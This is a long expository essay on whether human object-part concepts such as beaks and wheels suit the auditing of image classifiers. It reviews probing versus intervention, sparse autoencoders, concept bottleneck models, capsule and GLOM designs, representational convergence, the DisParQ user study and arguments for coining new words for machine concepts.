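# Whether Human Part-Whole Concepts Are the Right Vocabulary for Auditing Learned Representations

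## What it means to audit a network in terms of parts

A neural network that classifies images learns from examples, and nobody writes down the rules it follows, so people have to inspect it to find out what it relies on and where it will fail. This inspection is called an audit. Auditors of image networks tend to describe what they find by naming object parts, such as beaks, wheels or eyes. A part ontology is a fixed list of such parts that records which part belongs to which whole (a beak to a head, a head to a bird). Researchers disagree about whether these descriptions capture how a network works or impose a human scheme on it. Psychologists ask a parallel question about how far people themselves recognise things by their parts.

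An auditor might report that a network that identifies bird species from photographs "recognised the beak". Some classifiers generate such reports themselves. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then derives the species from the scores, so that a person can read and correct them. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined such models on CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In one type of model, blurring the body part that a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the effect of blurring a random patch. Although the scores changed little, blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

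Before asking whether the claim that a network "recognised the beak" is true, we should ask what it could mean. This requires a rough picture of how the network gets from the photograph to its answer.

### From pixels to layers of activity

A digital image is a grid of numbers. An image network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the previous layer, and the last layer gives a score for every class. The numbers computed between the image and the scores are the network's activity. The pattern they form carries information about the image and is called a representation.

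The basic tool of a convolutional network is the filter, a small grid of learned weights. The network slides the filter across the image, multiplies and adds at each position, and replaces negative results with zero. The result is a feature map, with high values wherever the image locally resembles the pattern that the filter responds to. Filters in the next layer slide over these maps. Each value in a map depends on a limited area of the original image, called its receptive field, which is the size of the filter in the first layer and much larger in higher layers. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, point out that this area is always square and rarely fits a part tightly. When a filter responds strongly to a square that contains a beak, it may therefore be responding to something else in the square.

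A vision transformer, by contrast, cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, a step called attention adds to each token a weighted mixture of all the others. After a few layers, the token from the beak also carries evidence from the rest of the picture, as Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams note in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026). An auditor therefore can't assume that activity at the beak's position is about the beak.

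According to a familiar account, a network's early layers detect colours and textures, its middle layers detect body parts such as eyes and ears, and its final layer combines these parts into animals. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, presents this account as something researchers still have to verify by looking inside the network.

Auditors who look inside a network must choose what to examine. A unit is a single neuron or filter. A feature is a property of the input that the activity tracks, such as blue plumage. Some units seem to track a single feature, but others respond strongly to things that seem unrelated, such as cats and cars. Researchers therefore also look at directions. If a layer has 768 units, its activity on one image is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and "more blue" may correspond to moving that point in a certain direction,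 with many units changing a little. Such a space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular, so a layer could in principle hold more features than it has units. This idea is called superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that it remains a hypothesis.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool built on that hypothesis. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity h as a sum

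h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where the d's are learned directions and nearly all of the z's are zero for any one input. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total size of the z's. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained one with 24,576 entries, 32 for each unit in the layer, on a vision transformer from CLIP, a system that learns to match images with captions. People then name the entries, usually by looking at the images that activate each one most. Many entries seem to match an object part, a texture or a piece of scenery, according to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), but the naming method can fail when an entry tracks something that has no single place in the picture. Nor is the list unique: Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic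 Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that the same activity can be broken down in more than one way.

The word "feature" can mislead here because researchers use it both for something in the network and for something in the world. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* separates the two with a distinction from philosophy. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that represents, such as a unit or a direction. The content is what it represents, such as a beak. An auditor can find the right vehicle and still get the content wrong. Network Dissection, for example, matches units with labelled image regions, but Räz objects that one region can be interpreted in several ways, since a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. Likewise, a unit that fires on beaks may be responding to any dark point against a light background.

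### What counts as a part

A semantic part is a region of an object that people can name, such as a beak. A geometric part is a simple solid. In geometric terms, a bird's head is a cone joined to a sphere, and the same cone could describe a carrot. *Object Recognition by a Minimally Pre-Trained System* (2021) summarises the psychologist Irving Biederman's "geons", a small set of such solids. A mere region is any portion of the image, whether or not it has a name, and it can matter a great deal to a classifier. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues allow for filters that respond to patches that recur across images of a class and help to distinguish it, but that nobody would name as parts. The line where a dark throat meets a pale breast might be such a patch.

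People easily confuse these senses of "part". *Prompting Image Generators for Training-free Primitive Shape Abstraction* (2026) describes a method for reducing objects to simple shapes. Its prompt asks a model to divide the object into parts such as legs, seat and wings, and to give each part a single geometric shape. This works for a chair, whose legs are roughly boxes, but less well for a bird. An open beak is one named part made of two solids, while the head and neck are two named parts that may form one smooth shape. An auditor who confuses the senses may wrongly take a network's response to cones as evidence that it represents beaks, or assume that a network that decides patch by patch must be deciding part by part.

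An audit also needs to separate part-of from kind-of. A sparrow is a kind of bird because every sparrow is a bird, whereas a beak is only part of a bird. *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) recovers kind-of hierarchies from networks by grouping classes whose representations lie close together. Closeness is a reasonable guide to kinds, because sparrows resemble other birds, but a poor guide to parts, because a wheel does not resemble a car. It can mislead even for kinds. In the paper's example, frog, cat, dog and horse may be grouped by biology or by the background the animals usually appear against.

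Finding a part and its whole in a network is also not enough to show that the network relates them as part and whole. *Light Cones For Vision* (2026) examines how a model could learn that a wheel is part of a car and not merely near it, and notes that common methods for splitting a scene into objects treat the car and the wheel as separate objects at the same level. A network could have one unit for beaks and another for birds without representing any relation between them. An auditor who presented those units as a part ontology would be adding the part-whole relation themselves.

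### Four claims in one sentence

With the vocabulary in place, the auditor's sentence turns out to cover at least four different claims:

- The beak is decodable. An outside classifier, called a probe, can read from the network's activity whether a beak is visible.
- The beak is used. Removing that information from the activity changes the network's output.
- The evidence is correctly credited. What the auditor puts down to the beak came from the beak.
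- The list is complete. The parts on it cover what the model relies on.

A toy network shows how the first claim can hold while the second fails. Its activity is a pair of numbers (h₁, h₂), where h₁ is 1 for blue plumage and 0 for brown, and h₂ is 1 when a beak is visible and 0 otherwise. Plumage colour and beak visibility vary independently, and the score for "blue jay" is 2 × h₁.

| Photograph | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Score with h₂ set to 0 |
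|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue bird, beak visible | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue bird, beak hidden | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Brown bird, beak visible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown bird, beak hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe on h₂ detects the beak without error, but setting h₂ to 0 changes none of the scores. An auditor who had only the probe could truthfully report that the beak is decodable, but that report would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know why the network answered "blue jay". *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a network adds three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two and another holds the third, but the output depends on neither, only on a unit that already holds the total.

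Decodability is a fairly easy standard to meet. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) describes a problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". When each layer depends only on the one before, a sufficiently powerful probe can decode from the input whatever can be decoded from a later layer, so the beak is decodable from the photograph itself. A probe is informative mainly when it is simple, because its success then shows that the information is in an accessible form. Hu and colleagues cite work that found the same gap in brains, where researchers could decode an object's category from broad stretches of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets a stricter standard than the usual one, under which a state represents something only if it carries information that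 the system itself can exploit. By that standard, h₂ does not represent the beak.

To show that a network uses its representation of a part, an auditor has to intervene on that representation. Stevens and colleagues took a photograph that the network classified as a blue jay and found a sparse autoencoder entry that appeared to stand for blue feathers. They turned that entry down, rebuilt the network's activity, added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and passed the result to the rest of the network. The network then predicted Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They found this one example by hand, but it is the right kind of evidence about what the network used to classify that photograph.

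A negative result is harder to interpret, because a network may keep the same information in several places. If the toy network had a third unit h₃ that copied h₂, and the score were 2 × max(h₂, h₃), setting h₂ to 0 would change nothing, even though the score would still depend entirely on the beak. The score would drop to 0 only if both units were set to 0. For this reason, Barez and colleagues warn against inferring from a negative result that the network doesn't use the information. Hu and colleagues add that later components can partly make up for the loss of an earlier one.

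A part score can come from the wrong part of the image even when it is accurate and the network uses it. Saralajew and colleagues built a variant of their bird model in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the location of the evidence was known. The patch fell near the right place 80% of the time for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. The model mostly scored body, wing and tail concepts from patches on the head. This happened because the usual preparation of CUB gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so whatever identifies the species also predicts all of its concepts, and heads identify species very well. With labels made separately for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports a similar error in two other models, whose heat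 maps highlighted the area around a hamster's eye for "pink mouth", though heat maps are only approximate. In vision transformers, attention makes it hard to rule out that information leaks between parts, and Tomczyk and colleagues measure this leakage by encoding each part on its own.

Completeness is the easiest of the four claims to forget, because a fixed list doesn't show what is missing from it. Räz likens this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best explanation from a bad lot may still be false. Researchers can still test how much a list covers. Saralajew and colleagues gave simple classifiers only the human annotations of each photograph, which covered 112 concepts, and the best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time. Two types of concept model trained on the same annotations reached 58% and 68%. Some of the extra accuracy may be legitimate, since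 the annotations are noisy and a yes-or-no label doesn't record how strong the evidence in an image is. But a probe that used only the better model's displayed scores named the right species 52% of the time, compared with 68% for the model itself. The rest of the information was in internal activity that the displayed scores don't show.

### Three positions

One answer to these difficulties is to keep the human part names, because people can understand and check them, but demand better evidence before applying them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that humans and machines have different concepts. They propose new words, or neologisms, for the machine concepts people need to learn and the human concepts people want to teach machines. Tomczyk and colleagues would instead build classifiers that compute their decisions from separate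 parts, so that the explanation and the computation are the same.

Much of their disagreement can be tested. If people do not recognise objects and faces through separate parts, part names may be a poor account even of human vision, and there is less reason to expect them to fit a network. If networks develop units for semantic parts without being explicitly trained to, and use both the parts and their arrangement, the case for new words is weaker. An auditor may care more about the practical question of whether a description in terms of parts helps people find faults they would otherwise miss.

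## The case for describing networks in human part terms

Human part names are familiar and easy to check, but that alone is no reason to expect them to fit a network. The case that they do fit draws on several lines of research and has four premises:

1. Objects consist of parts that recur and move together, so a system that predicts images well has reason to represent parts.
2. Parts can recombine, so a short list of them describes many objects.
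3. Models that learn from the same world converge on similar representations, and people live in that world too.
4. An audit has to end in words that a person can act on, and a person can point at a part, cover it up or dispute it.

The claims about prediction, recombination and convergence are empirical. The claim about audits is partly about what an audit is for, and no experiment could refute that part. But experiments can show whether people act better when given part descriptions than when given other kinds.

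### Parts that move together

When a car turns a corner, almost every pixel in its image changes, but the wheels keep their places on the body. A system that has to predict the next image can store that arrangement once instead of learning every view of a car separately. Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, makes a related argument about a network that has to return the colour at any location in an image. If images consist of familiar objects and objects consist of familiar parts, it is more efficient for the network to work in two stages, first from the scene to the object at that location and then from the object to the part. Given the vector for a face, the second stage returns a nose or a mouth depending on the location. Repeated parts, such as the legs of a centipede, add very little to what the network has to learn. Like Biederman, Hinton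 also holds that people parse objects into parts.

Hinton had already tried to build this structure into a network. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, divided its layers into capsules, small groups of neurons that each stand for one type of object or part. A capsule's output is a vector. Its length gives the probability that the part is present, and its direction encodes properties such as position, size and orientation. Each part capsule i multiplies its output uᵢ by a learned matrix to predict the output of every possible whole j:

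prediction of whole j from part i = Wᵢⱼuᵢ

The capsule for a whole takes a weighted sum of the predictions it receives, with weights that start out equal. The network then raises the weight of each prediction that agrees with the result, and repeats this a few times. If the nose and mouth capsules predict a face in the same place, both end up sending most of their output to the face capsule. If the mouth is on the forehead, the predictions disagree and the face capsule stays weak. The strong connections form a tree, with parts below wholes.

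On handwritten digits, the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25%, against 0.39% for a conventional network with more than four times as many parameters. On pairs of overlapping digits, the rates were 5.2% and 8.1%. On digits distorted in ways absent from training, a capsule network got 79% right and a conventional network of similar size got 66%. These results are roughly what one would expect if storing parts relative to wholes helps. But the parts of a digit are strokes and loops, and Hinton later acknowledged that capsules had not scaled well to larger datasets.

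Hinton's 2021 paper proposes an alternative called GLOM. It gives every location in the image a stack of about five vectors, one for each level of the tree. At a nostril, the stack might hold vectors for the nostril, the nose, the face and the person. The network repeatedly replaces each vector with a weighted average of its old value, predictions from the levels above and below, and similar vectors nearby at the same level. All the locations on a nose should settle on the same nose vector, and all the locations on a face should settle on the same face vector. An auditor could then read the tree from these "islands" of identical vectors. Hinton expected this to make networks much easier to interpret, but the paper "does not describe a working system".

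Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, built a working system on these ideas and tested it on datasets of small images. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*, still call an implementation of GLOM elusive. They propose representing a part and its whole as two vectors that can both rotate while the angle between them stays fixed, and they leave quantitative results to a later paper. *Light Cones For Vision* gives a wheel, a car body and a car the same position in space but different positions along a time-like axis, so that the relation between part and whole runs in only one direction.

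Modi and Rawat also report that their earlier system wrongly assumed that the layers of a transformer naturally encode part-whole hierarchies, which counts against the premise. The premise looks more secure for parts alone than for hierarchies of parts. *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) reports that the features of networks trained without labels already contain part-level structure, although standard vision transformers have no mechanism for making it explicit. A modified transformer with such a mechanism grouped image regions into parts better than existing methods, by 12 points on a standard measure of overlap. The premise would fail altogether if networks that predict images well carried no more information about parts than networks that predict them badly.

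### A short list for many objects

A network that represents wheels once can reuse that representation for cars, bicycles and prams. A list of 1,024 parts allows about 6 × 10³⁴ different sets of 16. Most of those sets describe nothing that exists, but a short list of parts could still cover a great many objects.

Deciding what counts as the same part is difficult. Hinton gives the example of a car's headlight and an eye. A capsule that stands for both can't help to tell a car from a face, but with separate capsules the network can't exploit the similar positions of headlights on cars and eyes on faces. GLOM avoids the choice by representing a part's identity as a vector, so a headlight and an eye can be alike in some respects and different in others. This helps the network recombine parts, but it also makes the representations correspond less closely to a part ontology, in which a thing either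 is an eye or isn't.

The case for recombination would be weaker if networks stored the parts of each kind of object separately, with nothing in common between a jay's beak and a finch's. It would also be weaker if a network lost much of its accuracy when it had to describe images with a short list of parts.

### Convergence on a shared representation

Even if parts are useful to a network, it might divide objects differently from people. The convergence argument is meant to make this less likely. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and sentences are like those shadows because they are partial records of one world.

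To compare two models, the researchers took an image, found its nearest neighbours in each model (the images that the model represented most similarly), and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to each other than those that performed badly. Better language models were also more similar to vision models when the researchers compared them on Wikipedia images and their captions.

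They suggest three causes. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world, in which each event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence. A model f learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At its optimum,

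f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant,

where P(a | b) is the probability of meeting a near b. If a appears near b eight times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is log 8. Because events, images and sentences match one to one, these probabilities are the same for all of them, so an image model and a text model arrive at the same similarities.

Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and, as Huh and colleagues point out, a picture can't easily convey a statement like "I believe in the freedom of speech". Consistent with this, they found better agreement when captions were more detailed. They also raise a possibility that matters for auditors. Because researchers often set out to build human-like systems, some of the convergence may reflect their choices rather than the world.

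The measured agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. However, chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours in a sample of 1,024 pairs.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether the trend was an artefact of model size. On some measures, wide models look similar even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the most similar pair of layers, and deep models have more pairs, so they are more likely to score high by chance. To correct for both, the team shuffled which caption went with which image and recomputed the similarity many times. They counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data rarely exceed. If the raw score is 0.4 and shuffled data exceed 0.3 only 5% of the time, the corrected score is (0.4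 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On one measure of global similarity, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and corrected similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models' representations became more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues think this refines the hypothesis rather than refutes it.

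Neither result is directly about parts. Two models can assign the same similarity to every pair of images and still have no unit in common, because rotating all the vectors in a space leaves their similarities unchanged. "Rosetta Neurons", which Huh and colleagues also cite, are closer to the required evidence because they are individual neurons that respond to the same pattern across a range of vision models.

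The argument also has to extend from networks to people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the testable predictions that larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that combine images with text should all match brain activity more closely. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) looks for a shared geometry directly in brain data, without imposing a network's features on it. That approach can show that brains resemble one another, but a shared vocabulary for audits would also require networks to resemble brains. Some critics accept the alignment but reject the explanation for it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls the appeal to an underlying reality unmotivated, and Hewitt and colleagues hold that humans and machines have different concepts anyway.

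### Words that a person can act on

Suppose an audit reports that a network recognises a car model by its number plate. An engineer can cover the plate in test photographs and see whether the answer changes, and a manager with no technical training can object that a number plate is a bad reason. Both would find this much harder if the audit reported that a certain direction in the ninth layer was active. Garau and colleagues make a similar point about people, who can see eyes and limbs, infer that they belong to one animal, and explain why they think so. The practical case for part descriptions would fail if people given them were no better at tasks like testing and challenging a network's reasons than people given other descriptions.

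Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, built a system in October 2026 that bears on this claim and on the claims about prediction and recombination. DisParQ learns a vocabulary of parts without class labels, part annotations or text. It starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer that other researchers trained on images without labels, and leaves that network unchanged. It then describes each image in four steps:

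1. It compares the features at every location with 1,024 learned reference vectors, one per concept, and keeps the 16 concepts that match the image best.
2. It assigns each location to exactly one of the 16, which divides the image into regions.
3. For each region, it records how the features differ from the concept's reference vector, and compresses the difference into a code called an attribute. The concept might be "wheel" and the attribute the type of wheel.
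4. A small decoder receives only the concepts, their locations and their attributes, and tries to reproduce DINOv2's vector for the whole image.

Training rewards both accurate reproduction and coherent, distinct regions that move with the image content, so the design favors concepts that look like parts.

The description preserved nearly all the information needed for classification. A simple classifier using it reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, compared with 83.4% using DINOv2 directly. This supports recombination, but the accuracy did not come from the list of parts alone. In a separate test, removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. Picking one concept out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, and each attribute adds another 96 bits.

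PartImageNet is a dataset with outlines for 40 types of part. When each DisParQ concept was given its most common part label, that label was correct for 81.5% of the labelled area. But the single best concept for each part overlapped with it by only 16.3% on average across images. This was still higher than for any rival method, including one whose concepts come from language. Several concepts therefore seem to share each human part. In close-ups of animals, for example, DisParQ found snouts, eyes, ears and fur where the annotators had marked only a head.

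Parts may be less useful to a network that only has to name the class. When Pardyl and colleagues used a rival method, ProtoQuant, to retrain DINOv2 to classify, its accuracy on PartImageNet rose from 85.2% to 89.1%, while the overlap between its concepts and the labelled parts fell from 33.7% to 9.3%. But class labels can't fully explain the drop, because part quality also fell when a second method, PIP-Net, retrained the network without them.

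#### Removing one concept at a time

To find out which concepts a prediction depends on, the researchers remove one concept and decode the rest again. They give its locations to the best-matching of the remaining concepts and measure how far the score for the predicted class drops. They divide each positive drop by the sum of the positive drops. If removing five concepts lowers the score by 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and removing the others doesn't lower it, the four largest drops account for 7/8, or 87.5%, of the total.

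Across 25 example images, the four largest contributions accounted for 56 to 100% of the positive drops, and the largest alone for 17 to 52%. If all 16 concepts mattered equally, four would account for 25%. For a blue jay, the head and wing accounted for 81%. For a BMW X5, the leading concepts included the number plate, a reason an auditor would want to dispute.

The percentages are shares of the total drop, so they don't measure how much of the original score the concepts explain. The test also shows what DisParQ's decoder uses, which may differ from what another classifier built on DINOv2 would use. Leakage is another problem, because DINOv2 mixes information between locations before DisParQ assigns concepts. The attributes of a single concept tend to group by species or make of car, so removing "head" may remove evidence about the species that came from elsewhere in the picture. Pardyl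 and colleagues warn that coherent concepts may still encode spurious correlations and do not establish that a prediction is causally grounded.

#### The study with 120 participants

The researchers recruited 120 native English speakers online and compared DisParQ with PIP-Net and with CFM, the method whose concepts come from language. Each person answered 42 questions without knowing which method had produced which concept. Each concept was among the four most important for the model's prediction on a randomly chosen image of a bird, a car or one of the varied objects in PartImageNet.

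In half the questions, participants saw image patches illustrating one concept and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the patches showed the same feature. DisParQ scored significantly higher overall than the other two methods, but on PartImageNet participants rated all three similarly low.

In the other half, they saw the same kind of illustration beside a new image with four marked regions, and chose the region the model had assigned to the concept, or "none of the above". Random guessing would be right at most 25% of the time.

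| Method | All | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |

DisParQ's lead was significant in every comparison except the one with PIP-Net on birds. People could therefore often work out where the model would find a concept, even on PartImageNet, where they had rated the concepts as inconsistent. They still chose wrongly in nearly a third of cases. They also never had to name a concept or spot a model's mistake, both of which an auditor has to do.

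## The case that models need words of their own

Nobody in the DisParQ study had to name a concept, which is the step where Hewitt and colleagues think audits go wrong. An auditor who calls a learned concept "head" has decided, often after looking at a few images, that it matches a human concept. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that such matches are rarely as good as they look, and that people should coin new words for what they find.

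The argument begins with two sets of concepts, those that people have (H) and those that a machine has (M). The sets overlap, but each also contains concepts that the other lacks. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, surprised expert players with its 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move may have rested on a pattern that people had never noticed, which would be a concept found only in M, but nobody has yet worked out what the pattern is. Hewitt and colleagues also expect that concepts which seem to belong to both sets would turn out to differ on close inspection. This claim matters most for auditors who use part names, because "beak" and "wheel" are the sort of concepts that seem to be shared.

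Their main example is the "sentiment neuron". In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language network whose activity matched the positive or negative tone of sentences fairly well, and they named it after sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues worry about confirmation bias here, though they don't think the label was bad. Researchers hope to find human-like concepts in networks, and a familiar name encourages them to stop looking once they have found one. Calling the unit's concept "sentiment-M" would have reminded them that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they had yet to discover. An auditor of bird classifiers could likewise label a unit "beak-M" until someone had checked what else activates it.

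A useful word also needs the right level of detail. People would almost never use a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues consider a complete account of a network's arithmetic too detailed and a bare record of its inputs and outputs too broad. They want words in between, which people can reuse and combine with the rest of the language.

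### Three ways to do without new words

One rival view, related to the convergence argument, is that the gap between human and model concepts will close by itself as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a model fail, will probably persist, and that machines that outperform people will widen the gap. The first reply is a forecast, and the second depends on why a machine performs better. A chess program can beat a champion by calculating further with familiar concepts, so winning doesn't by itself show that it has new ones. The second reply is also weaker for birds and cars, which people already recognise well.

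Another view is that existing words are enough, because a long enough combination of them can describe any concept. Hewitt and colleagues largely grant this, but object that long descriptions are clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". That is a good reason to coin a word for something that comes up often. But it is a weaker claim than the paper's title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, and an auditor who needs to describe an odd concept only once can write the long description.

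The last view is that a complete map of a model's features and their functions would explain everything it does. Hewitt and colleagues answer that such maps become unmanageable in large models. They add that neuroscientists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map did not lead them to understand it. This is a good argument against relying on wiring diagrams, but a weaker one against a map that also records what each feature does, which the worm's diagram does not. Whether such a map is possible depends on what features are, which researchers dispute.

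### How people and networks sort the same objects

Hewitt and colleagues assume that human and machine concepts differ. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people and networks the same task. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the others. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the largest collection of such choices, which holds 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people to pictures of 1,854 objects.

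Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, put VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs, through the same task. For each set of three images, they measured the similarity of each pair in the network's next-to-last layer and counted the image left out of the most similar pair as the odd one out. They simulated 20 million choices this way, then looked for a short list of dimensions that would predict them, and did the same for the human choices. Each object gets a weight on each dimension. The weights are never negative and most are close to zero, and two objects with high weights on the same dimensions are likely to be paired.

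The human choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70. Overall, the two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55. Correlations between matched dimensions reached 0.80 for the best pairs and fell steadily for the rest. Raters who didn't know where a dimension came from judged most human dimensions to be about meaning, such as whether something is food. They judged many more of the network's to be about appearance, such as roundness, or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions.

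The result most relevant to naming concerns network dimensions that had seemed to match human ones. Mahner and colleagues first checked the labels of the network's dimensions with the usual tools. They made heat maps of the regions that mattered, generated images that scored as high as possible on a dimension, and changed the colour, shape or background of existing images. All three checks broadly supported the labels, so an auditor with only these tools would have confidently labelled one dimension "animal". The differences appeared only when the researchers compared the network's dimensions with the human ones. On the dimension that corresponded to "animal", the network gave some animals very low values and gave high values to cages, mesh and various natural objects. On the one that corresponded to "string", it gave high values to things that weren't stringy, perhaps because they were thin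 and curved.

This is good evidence for the premise, but it has limits. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that people agree with each other on the task only 67.22% of the time, where guessing would give 33%, so no model could be expected to match individual answers more often than that. People are also judging which things are alike, and they may answer from what they know about objects even if they recognise them by appearance. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether human recognition also has a visual bias. Finally, the dimensions describe whole objects, so a network could differ from people in what it treats as an animal and still match them on beaks.

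### What it takes to have a concept

To say which concepts a network shares with people, we first need to define "having a concept". Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions, which correspond roughly to "decodable" and "used". Some part of the model must be active when the concept applies, and removing or altering that part must remove or alter the concept's role in the prediction. A human concept, on his account, is one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. The set of human concepts, H, therefore changes over time. "Smartphone" wasn't a human concept a century ago, and a concept that only a machine has today becomes a human one once somebody learns to use it and can communicate about it effectively.

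Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, which would not work if the network had learned only accidental patterns in its original data. Testing with concept activation vectors starts from example images that people have sorted by whether they show a concept. The method finds the direction in the network's activity that separates the two groups and checks whether moving along it changes the prediction. Researchers used it to find that one network relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. But the method needs examples of the concept, so it can't discover one that people don't have.

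The evidence for non-human concepts comes mainly from adversarial examples. Adding noise too faint for people to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, so the classifier must rely on something that people ignore. Freiesleben cites work suggesting that much of what classifiers pick up and people ignore is informative. For example, a certain fine texture may be a reliable sign of a sweater, even though nobody recognises sweaters that way. He speculates that there are many more useful concepts of this kind than human ones.

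He is much more sceptical that networks keep human concepts in single units. In the original Network Dissection study, even the best units shown overlapped with the labelled image regions by no more than 30%, and the researchers counted a unit as a match if the overlap was at least 4%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Removing matched units lowered accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on average and by 50% in an extreme case. The small average is weaker evidence than it seems, because the other 36 airplane units may have made up for the missing one. The overlap figures are stronger evidence. If a unit called "wheel" responds mostly to places where there are no wheels, its name creates the problem that Hewitt and colleagues fear.

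### The traveller who lacked the concept of depth

A list of human concepts can be misleading even when every name on it is accurate, because a concept missing from the list can distort the relations between the others. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) illustrates this with a "flatworlder" who navigates the Earth using only two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other, and the flatworlder takes this for a law. But the law ignores depth, and a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles.

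The size of the effect is easy to work out if distances are measured along a sphere at the traveller's depth, as in the paper's simulation. The Earth's radius is about 6,371 kilometres.

| Position | To the North Pole | To the South Pole |
|---|---|---|
| On the equator, at the surface | 10,007 km | 10,007 km |
| 1,000 km further north, at the surface | 9,007 km | 11,007 km |
| 1,000 km beneath the equator | 8,437 km | 8,437 km |

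The missing concept is depth. Parisini and colleagues call it a frustrating concept, and they define the term by the signs of three relations. Take two known concepts, r and l, and a hidden one, j. The three are frustrated if

sign(r with l) ≠ sign(r with j) × sign(l with j).

The two polar distances tend to move in opposite directions, so the left side is negative. Greater depth shortens both distances, so both relations on the right are negative and their product is positive. The two sides have opposite signs, and no description that uses only the two distances can explain the traveller's position.

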